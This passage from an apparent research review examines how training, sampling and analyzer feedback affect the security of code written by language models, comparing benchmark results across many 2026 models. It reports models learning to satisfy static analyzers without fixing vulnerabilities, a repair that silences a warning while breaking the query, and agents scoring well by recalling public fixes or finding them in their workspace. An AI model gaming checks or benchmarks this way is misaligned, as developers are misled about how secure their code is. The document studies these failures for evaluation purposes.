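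*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* found a similar gap between CodeQL's ratings and a stricter standard that combined several analyzers with functional tests. CodeQL rated 66.3% of SVEN's programs secure, but only 7.0% met the stricter standard. For PromSec the figures were 98.5% and 15.5%. Between 37% and 60% of all the programs didn't work, and the analyzers rated a disproportionate share of the broken ones secure. Because these figures compare two ways of grading the same programs, they show how misleading a CodeQL score can be, but not whether SVEN's programs were better or worse than the original model's.

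### One training signal used in three ways

Dai and colleagues still relied on static analyzers to judge security, and the training methods they tested date from 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, Kadam graded newer models by running CWEval's security tests and BaxBench's attacks.

The training signal for his two Gemma 4 models combined unit tests with the findings of three tools: Bandit, the style checker Pylint, and Safety. He used it in three ways:

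1. Filtered fine-tuning used only solutions that passed their tests and raised no findings.
2. Preference training used pairs of solutions that both passed, with the one that had fewer findings marked as better.
3. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward for passing the tests without any findings. The design follows REAL.

All three used LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original model's weights alone and learns a small set of additional ones.

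Kadam gave every method the same number of model calls, four in the main comparison, whereas most experiments would compare one answer from the trained model with one from the original. The untrained model used its calls for best-of-n sampling. It wrote four programs, those that failed the examples in the task description were discarded, and a ranker chose the one with the lowest count of findings, weighted by seriousness. The trained models also wrote four programs each and used the same ranker, so any remaining difference comes from the training, not from extra attempts.

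The table also includes a feedback loop, in which the untrained model uses its calls to revise one program in response to the analyzers' findings. The flagged column gives the share of answers to 470 Python requests from Stack Overflow in which the analyzer SonarQube reported at least one security problem. The other columns give joint rates.

| | Flagged | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 31B** | | | |
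| Untrained, one attempt | 44.8% | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| Untrained, best of 4 | 35.6% | 55.4% | 40.1% |
| Untrained, feedback loop | 15.4% | 56.3% | 38.4% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, best of 4 | 32.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% |
| Preference training, best of 4 | 28.5% | 54.8% | 39.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 4 | 27.7% | 56.2% | 38.2% |
| *Margin of error* | *±2.9* | *±7.4* | *±3.8* |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | | | |
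| Untrained, one attempt | 48.7% | 47.3% | 30.2% |
| Untrained, best of 4 | 38.3% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| Untrained, feedback loop | 16.5% | 52.7% | 36.3% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, best of 4 | 30.8% | 55.8% | 37.6% |
| Preference training, best of 4 | 29.9% | 56.4% | 35.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 4 | 28.9% | 53.2% | 38.5% |
| *Margin of error* | *±4.0* | *±8.3* | *±3.9* |

The margins apply to differences from the untrained model's best of 4. To calculate them, Kadam took the difference on each task, redrew the set of tasks at random many times, and recorded how much the average difference varied. If a difference is larger than the margin, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

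All three kinds of training reduced the flagged share by more than the margin on both models, and reinforcement learning reduced it most. None changed either joint rate by more than the margin. On the 31-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning lowered the flagged share by 8 points, while the BaxBench rate fell by 1.9 points.

The first row for each model shows why the matched budget matters. Reinforcement learning scores 5.2 points higher on BaxBench than a single attempt from the untrained model (38.2% versus 33.0%). But four attempts and a ranker raise the untrained model's score by 7.1 points. Some of REAL's reported gain might likewise have been available without training.

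### Why fewer alarms did not mean fewer successful attacks

One explanation is that the models learned to satisfy the analyzers without writing more secure code. SonarQube, which counted the flagged programs, runs its own analysis but also imports reports from Pylint, Bandit and Safety. The column that improved, the count of flagged programs, therefore relies partly on tools that also supplied the training signal.

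The gain could also be real but limited to short Python programs. The flagged share was measured on short Python answers, while BaxBench tasks require complete web backends. Bandit also checks only Python, while BaxBench and CWEval include other languages. Running exploits against the programs written for the 470 Python requests would distinguish between the two explanations, but such tests are difficult to write for those tasks.

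The training signal also rewarded tidy code more than security. It rewarded code with no findings at all, and the 31-billion-parameter model's code had about 27 maintainability issues per thousand lines on one set of tasks, compared with about 5 security issues per thousand lines on another. A signal restricted to vulnerabilities might improve security more.

The margins are also consistent with a modest benefit. For reinforcement learning on the 31-billion-parameter model, the BaxBench result is compatible with anything from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 1.9. On the smaller model, the range is from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.3. CWEval has only 119 tasks, and its results don't rule out a gain of 8 points on the larger model or 11 on the smaller one.

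Filtered fine-tuning is the closest of the three to data filtering, but Kadam didn't fine-tune a copy on unfiltered solutions, so his experiment can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of fine-tuning. Improta and colleagues did separate them, using two copies of DeepSeek-Coder.

The training did not clearly reduce general programming ability. On HumanEval+, the larger Gemma model solved between 85% and 88% of the problems after training, compared with 94% for the untrained model's best of 4. The trained versions of the smaller model did better than the untrained version's best of 4. HumanEval+ is old enough that both models have probably seen its problems, and the larger model was already near the maximum score. On programming contests held after 1 July 2026, none of the trained models differed from its untrained version by more than the margin.

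### Sampling and ranking without training

Best-of-4 sampling raised the BaxBench joint rate by about 7 points on three open models. On the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 58.5% to 60.5%, a gain within the margin of error. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it requires four times as many calls on every task, which is a serious drawback for a product that millions of people use.

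Extra attempts are of limited help because the 31-billion-parameter model evidently tends to repeat the same problem on the same task. Its single attempts were flagged 44.8% of the time. If four attempts at a task were independent, all four would be flagged only about 4% of the time, and the ranker could nearly always find a clean program. The actual rate was 35.6%. A ranker can't choose a program that uses a placeholder if all four paste the input into the query. Training can change what the model writes on such tasks, which may be why it lowered the flagged share further.

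Selection can also exploit a weak detector, as training can. The more programs the ranker chooses from, the more likely one of them looks clean for the wrong reason. With more than four samples, the 31-billion-parameter model's joint rate on CWEval fell by more than the margin, even though the analyzers reported fewer maintainability problems.

Kadam tried five other ways to spend the four calls:

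- telling the model to write high-quality code
- having it plan before writing
- asking it to criticize and revise its own answer
- giving the answer to a second copy of the same model that acts as a reviewer
- supplying examples of secure code

None of them beat best-of-4 by more than the margin on any security measure with any of the four models in the main experiment. With a single call, the instruction to write high-quality code raised the larger Gemma model's CWEval rate by 11 points but lowered the other three models' rates by 1 to 9 points.

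### Feeding the findings back to the model

The feedback loop, which involves no training, produced by far the largest drop in flagged programs. It follows an algorithm that *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) tested on GPT-4o. Software scans a program with Bandit and Pylint, marks a few of the problems in the code, and asks the model to fix them, starting with the most serious. After ten rounds, the share of programs with security issues fell from over 40% to 13%. The same tools supplied the feedback and measured the improvement.

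One of their examples shows how a repair can satisfy an analyzer and still fail. A function counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit objects because the function pastes the table's name into the query. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

This repair, which resembles the standard fix for SQL injection, uses a placeholder for a table name. The database rejects the query every time, because a placeholder can stand only for a value, such as an email address. Blyth and colleagues still count the problem as resolved. A correct repair would check the name against a list of permitted tables.

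The algorithm guards against repairs like this by never replacing a program that passes its tests with one that fails them. If both versions fail, it keeps the one with fewer findings. According to Kadam, the loop raised the share of working programs from 38.2% to 47.8%. More than half therefore still failed at the end, and for those programs the tests didn't limit what the model could do to remove a finding.

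Kadam's version of the loop addresses up to three findings per round and keeps a revision only if it passes the examples in the task and reduces the number of findings. With Claude Opus 5.5, the flagged share fell from 31.2% with best-of-4 to 13.8% with the loop, while the BaxBench joint rate went from 60.5% to 61.5%. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the flagged share fell from 37.8% to 16.1%, and the BaxBench rate went from 34.0% to 30.5%. All the BaxBench differences, including those for the two Gemma models, are within the margins.

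The results on CWEval are slightly more favorable to the loop. The joint rate was 0.9 to 5.0 points higher with the loop than with best-of-4 on all four main models. On nine other current models, the difference ranged from −0.5 to +7.2 points. None of the four main models' gains exceeds its margin of error, but their consistent direction suggests a small real improvement on short tasks. The flagged share fell by 17 to 22 points on the same four models, so only a small part of that reduction appears to carry over to working, secure code.

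Any team that plans to train a model against an analyzer should include this loop in the comparison. The loop is better than training was at producing code that raises few alarms, and the team can add new rules without retraining the model. The advantage of training is that it doesn't require extra computation for every program the model writes.

### Published methods on one model

Kadam designed the three training runs himself. In a separate experiment, he tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. He adapted the inventors' code for 43 and rebuilt the rest from the papers. Where possible, he first checked whether his version could reproduce a result the inventors had reported, and it came within 5% in 48 of 52 cases.

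Of the 66 techniques, 29 aimed to improve security. These include training methods and methods that change the prompt or the choice of tokens. Compared with best-of-n sampling at about four calls per task, 23 of the 29 triggered fewer alarms from CyberSecEval's analyzer, but only 6 had a higher joint rate on CWEval.

These counts ignore the margins of error, which are typically about 6 points for CWEval. But if the 29 techniques were as good as best-of-n, about half of them would beat it on CWEval by chance. Only 6 did, so as a group they probably did worse. This is partly because many of them use less compute, calling the model fewer than four times.

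Of the 66 techniques, only CodeChain, which aims at readability and maintainability, beat best-of-n by more than the margin on its main measure. Twenty-two did worse by more than the margin. With so many comparisons, one or two such wins would be likely by chance even if no technique were better than best-of-n.

Ten of the 66 techniques train the model. They include SafeCoder, REAL and some methods designed to make code faster, so their totals don't describe security training alone:

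| Compared with | Training methods ahead on every target measure |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, one attempt | 7 of 10 |
| Untrained model, best of 2 | 3 of 10 |
| Untrained model, best of about 4 | 0 of 10 |

Nine of the ten methods use roughly one call per task, so the first row is the fairest measure of what training adds to a single answer. By that measure training often helps, though these are also point estimates and some of the seven gains may be due to chance. The second row is more favourable to training than it looks, because most of the methods were compared against twice as many calls. If a trained model can match the best of two attempts with one, it halves the number of calls needed for every later answer. Kadam didn't count the training itself, which took between several hours and a few days per run.

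### How far the results extend

Kadam worked alone, and nobody else has yet repeated the experiments. That matters most for the comparison of techniques, where a mistake in rebuilding a technique would make that technique look worse than it is. He ran every configuration three times, and the security tests and attacks require little personal judgement.

His conclusions about training also come from only one family of models. Small LoRA adapters may change a model less than full training would, and the reinforcement learning didn't use executed attacks as its reward, as SecureVibe did. The results therefore apply mainly to training against static analyzers. They don't rule out larger gains from a reward that tests whether an attack succeeds. That design remains more promising because it measures something much closer to the actual goal.

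## Insecure code from released models and coding agents

The experiments described so far changed a model's training and measured the effect. Released models differ in many ways at once, and their developers publish little about their training. Measurements of these models show how much insecure code programmers can expect, but provide much less evidence about whether filtering or reinforcement learning made a difference.

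### Thirteen models in October 2026

Kadam measured thirteen models without giving them extra attempts or further training. Each model wrote single programs for CWEval and BaxBench, and worked as an agent on the SusVibes feature requests. These are the results for nine of them, including the three strongest:

| Model | CWEval, joint rate | BaxBench, joint rate | SusVibes, working | SusVibes, working and secure | Insecure share of working SusVibes solutions |
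|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.9% | 58.5% | 94.6% | 56.5% | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.8% | 57.4% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.7% | 56.2% | 91.3% | 47.7% | 48% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.7% | 50.7% | 83.2% | 44.1% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.4% | 49.1% | 84.4% | 42.2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 62.2% | 44.7% | 80.1% | 37.4% | 53% |
| MiniMax M3 | 58.4% | 40.4% | 66.6% | 27.3% | 59% |
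| Gemma 4 31B | 49.5% | 33.0% | 32.6% | 5.9% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 26.4% | 29.6% | 4.9% | 83% |

More capable models write more secure code. Across the thirteen models, scores on recent programming contests have a correlation of 0.97 with BaxBench scores and 0.95 with CWEval scores. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both benchmarks measure the share of programs that work and are also secure, which rises when more programs work. But stronger models also have a smaller share of insecure programs among their working solutions, and static analyzers find fewer security problems in their code, from 5.1 per thousand lines for gpt-oss-120b down to 3.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

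Kadam's figure of about four in ten SusVibes tasks with working but insecure code hides both differences between models and progress over time. Out of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solves about 95, 38 of them insecurely, while MiniMax M3 solves 67, 39 of them insecurely. When Zhao and colleagues introduced SusVibes in 2025, their best agent for working code, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 57.0% of the tasks but only 11.8% securely. It left working but insecure code in 45% of tasks, not far above the 38% for Claude Opus 5.5, although the share of tasks solved securely has since risen almost fivefold, to about 57%.

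SusVibes is also harder than everyday programming. Each task is based on a feature that a human developer wrote with a vulnerability, which someone later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature from the project and asked agents to write it again, without mentioning the vulnerability. They kept a task only if the original code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so the original code would have a joint rate of zero.

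Evidence from everyday work is less alarming but also less precise. Kadam's review cites a study in which a language model found at least one sign of insecurity in 38.9% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by five coding agents. In another study he cites, which matched agents' code with human code, the agents' code was less likely to contain such signs (odds ratio 0.63).

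### Remembered fixes

The fixes behind SusVibes are public, so a model may have learned some of them in training. The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard on an extended, 200-task version of the benchmark. Compagna (2026), in *Recall Not Reasoning*, reported that some new models' security scores there were too high, partly because agents had recalled the project's own fix or found it in files left in their workspace. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor that summarized the results, agents had cheated on 38 of the 200 tasks, 33 of them by recall.

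After these checks, the best agent on the June leaderboard, Cursor with GPT-5.5, solved 84.9% of the tasks but only 24.0% securely, less than half of what Kadam measured for the two strongest models in October. Random variation is too small to explain the gap, since Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty of a score at two to three points. The extra tasks don't seem to explain it either, since SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.5% in Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark* and a similar 6.5% in the original experiments. Kadam tested newer models, which may explain much of the difference, but recall could explain some of it. A recalled fix raises the score without helping a developer whose project is private.

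### A solver that searches for overflows

For *Broken by Default*, published in April 2026, the two founders of Cobalt AI had seven models write a program for each of 500 security-sensitive prompts. They checked the 3,500 programs with their company's own tool, COBALT, which found a vulnerability in 55.8% of them:

| Model | Programs with a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.6% |
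| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4% |
| Mistral Large | 57.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% |

COBALT first looks for suspicious operations, such as reserving an amount of memory that depends on a variable. It then passes the arithmetic to Z3, a solver that searches for numbers that meet given conditions. For example, `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` reserves 4 bytes for each of `n` integers. COBALT uses Z3 to check whether the product can be smaller than `n` in 32-bit arithmetic. It can when `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, because the product, 2³² + 4, wraps round to 4. The program then reserves space for one integer but writes more than a billion.

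Z3 confirmed 1,055 findings, while the others are based on pattern matching. A confirmed finding shows that some value of `n` causes an overflow, but not that an attacker can supply that value. Most current computers do this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, where the same `n` causes no overflow. The founders tried to trigger seven selected flaws by running code and succeeded with six, including an SQL injection.

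In an earlier round with 50 prompts, CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs in which Z3 had confirmed a flaw. A filter or reward based on CodeQL would therefore miss whichever of these flaws are exploitable.

Asking for secure code made little difference on the same 50 prompts. Across five models, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or by ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse. None of the five was among the strongest models of 2026, so the result may not hold for those.

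### Differences between languages

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, whose comparison first appeared in May 2026, had five models complete their ten unfinished programs in each of four languages. Each model made ten attempts at every program. The table shows the share of completions with at least one weakness before any fine-tuning or security prompting:

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o4-mini | DeepSeek R1 32B |
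|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 90% | 90% | 83% | 89% | 84% |
| Java | 87% | 70% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Python | 81% | 63% | 77% | 52% | 65% |
| Go | 48% | 40% | 59% | 43% | 53% |

CodeQL did most of the grading, so some of the difference between languages probably comes from its rules. In JavaScript, the most common finding was sending unchecked data to an outside service, followed by a missing limit on how often someone can make a request. CodeQL didn't detect some weaknesses in Go, so the researchers wrote an extra script to find them. They call the findings weaknesses rather than confirmed vulnerabilities because they didn't test whether an attacker could exploit them.

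### One model with very different rates

GPT-4.1 wrote vulnerable code 54% of the time in *Broken by Default* and between 48% and 90% of the time in the comparison of languages. The model is nominally the same in both, so most of this spread must come from the tests.

The choice of tasks strongly affects the measured share of vulnerable code. In *Broken by Default*, that share was 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. The headline figure of 55.8% is the average of these five numbers and would be 42% without the first two.

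The studies also treat broken programs differently. COBALT and CodeQL can flag a program whether or not it works. Claude Opus 5.5's joint rate on BaxBench was 58.5%, but some of the other 41.5% of programs failed their functional tests, so attacks did not necessarily succeed against all of them. The models also come from different generations. GPT-4o was already old when Cobalt AI tested it, so its 62.4% is not a good estimate for Claude Opus 5.5.

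### What laboratories disclose

It is hard to find a public statement by a leading laboratory that it deletes vulnerable code from its training data or rewards a model for secure code. Laboratories keep most details of their data and rewards private, so some may well do both without saying so.

Kadam compiled what developers reported about 39 groups of models released between January 2025 and October 2026. Developers reported evaluating the security of the models' code for only four groups: xAI's recent Grok models, Meta's Muse Spark series, and the groups containing Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.5. A developer that ran such an evaluation did not necessarily train its models to write more secure code.

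Laboratories also publish other security results that readers can easily mistake for evidence about secure code. The abstract of Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists tests of safeguards, honesty, agentic safety and dangerous capabilities. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether people could misuse coding agents and whether the model resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, up from 47.9% for GPT-5.5. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* points out that skill at exploiting vulnerabilities is not the same as writing code without them.

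Developers of open models say more about their data. OpenCoder's developers filtered code with more than 130 language-specific rules, and Seed-Coder's developers used a model to score readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Kadam concludes that developers of large pretraining pipelines filter for properties like these but report only tests of whether the code works. The company aiXcoder scanned code for vulnerabilities before pretraining its 2024 model but published no security results.

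### Improvement without a known cause

Suppose a laboratory's new model scores ten points higher on BaxBench than the previous one. The laboratory may have filtered vulnerable code out of the training data, but it may also have made the model larger, trained it on newer code, extended its reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks, and let it reason for longer. Any of these changes could have raised the score, and so could benchmark answers in the newer training data. To measure the filter's effect, the laboratory would have to train a second version of the same model without the filter.

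Comparing laboratories doesn't isolate the effect of security training. Among Kadam's thirteen models, contest scores and BaxBench scores have a correlation of 0.97, so contest scores alone account for about 94% of the variation in BaxBench scores. That leaves little for security training to explain separately, but the laboratories with the strongest models may also do the most security training, in which case the correlation would include its effect.

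When Kadam trained models against static analyzers, the number of alarms fell but the joint rates didn't clearly change. Stronger released models do better on both measures, so training against analyzers is unlikely to be the main reason for their lead. Rewards based on security tests, or a general gain in programming skill, could still explain it.

Models that are better at coding aren't always correspondingly better at writing secure code. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.1% of the SusVibes tasks with SWE-agent, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the advantage of solving more tasks, the researchers then compared security only on tasks that all four of their models had solved. Averaged over three agent programs, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to these tasks were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The comparison covers fewer than 40 tasks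 for each agent program, so Gemini 3 Pro may not really be worse, but the results show no sign that its security improved along with its coding ability.

### Why whole projects are harder

The average project in SusVibes has 236,000 lines of code in almost 1,200 files. In a project of that size, whether a function is secure often depends on code elsewhere.

One task asks for the function in Django, a web framework, that checks a password at login. A simplified version of what an agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet wrote looks like this:

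```python
def verify_password(password, encoded):
    if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
        return False
    return get_hasher(encoded).verify(password, encoded)
```

The function always returns the correct result, but its timing can reveal to an attacker that an account exists. Checking a password is deliberately slow, and Django's login code spends about the same time on a username that doesn't exist so that nobody can tell the two cases apart. The early `return False` skips the slow step, so an account without a usable password produces a faster reply than a nonexistent username. The secure version runs a fake password check before returning. Nothing in this function alone would justify filtering it out, because the early return is dangerous only in combination with the login code.

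Missing access checks cause a similar problem. Suppose a shop's website checks, in a separate file, that a customer owns an invoice before it calls `show_invoice`. The function is then safe without its own check. In a project without that separate check, the same function lets any visitor read any invoice. A filter that examines each function in isolation must give both copies the same label, so it will mislabel one of them.

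A project has an insecure dependency when it lists an outside package in a version that has a known flaw. Because the flaw is in the package rather than the project's own code, a filter has to look up the package's name and version in a database of vulnerabilities. Safety, one of the tools in Kadam's training signal, does this for Python. A model's knowledge of these flaws also goes out of date. Gemma 4's training data ends in January 2025, so the model can't have learned about flaws discovered later. An agent that can search a current database while it works is more likely to avoid such packages than a model that relies on its training.

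A reward based on running the project can catch all three kinds of flaw, but only if someone has written the right test. SusVibes averages 67 functional tests per task but only 3.5 security tests. Some of the original security tests accepted only the project developer's own approach, so Zhao and colleagues had to revise them by hand. Training with the unrevised tests as the reward would have penalized other secure solutions.

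SecureVibe's reinforcement learning also gives each whole attempt a single score, so the model needs many attempts to learn which of its decisions mattered. One attempt can involve many decisions. Agents in Kadam's experiments made an average of 37 requests to their model per task, and the reference solutions in SusVibes average 175 lines, of which the security fix accounts for about 30.

Warning the agent about the risk helps only slightly. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which CWE to avoid, its joint rate rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they instead asked it to choose the relevant CWEs itself, it picked about seven per task, although most tasks have only one, and often missed the right one. This raised its joint rate from 11.8% to 14.5% but lowered the share of tasks it solved from 57.0% to 50.0%.
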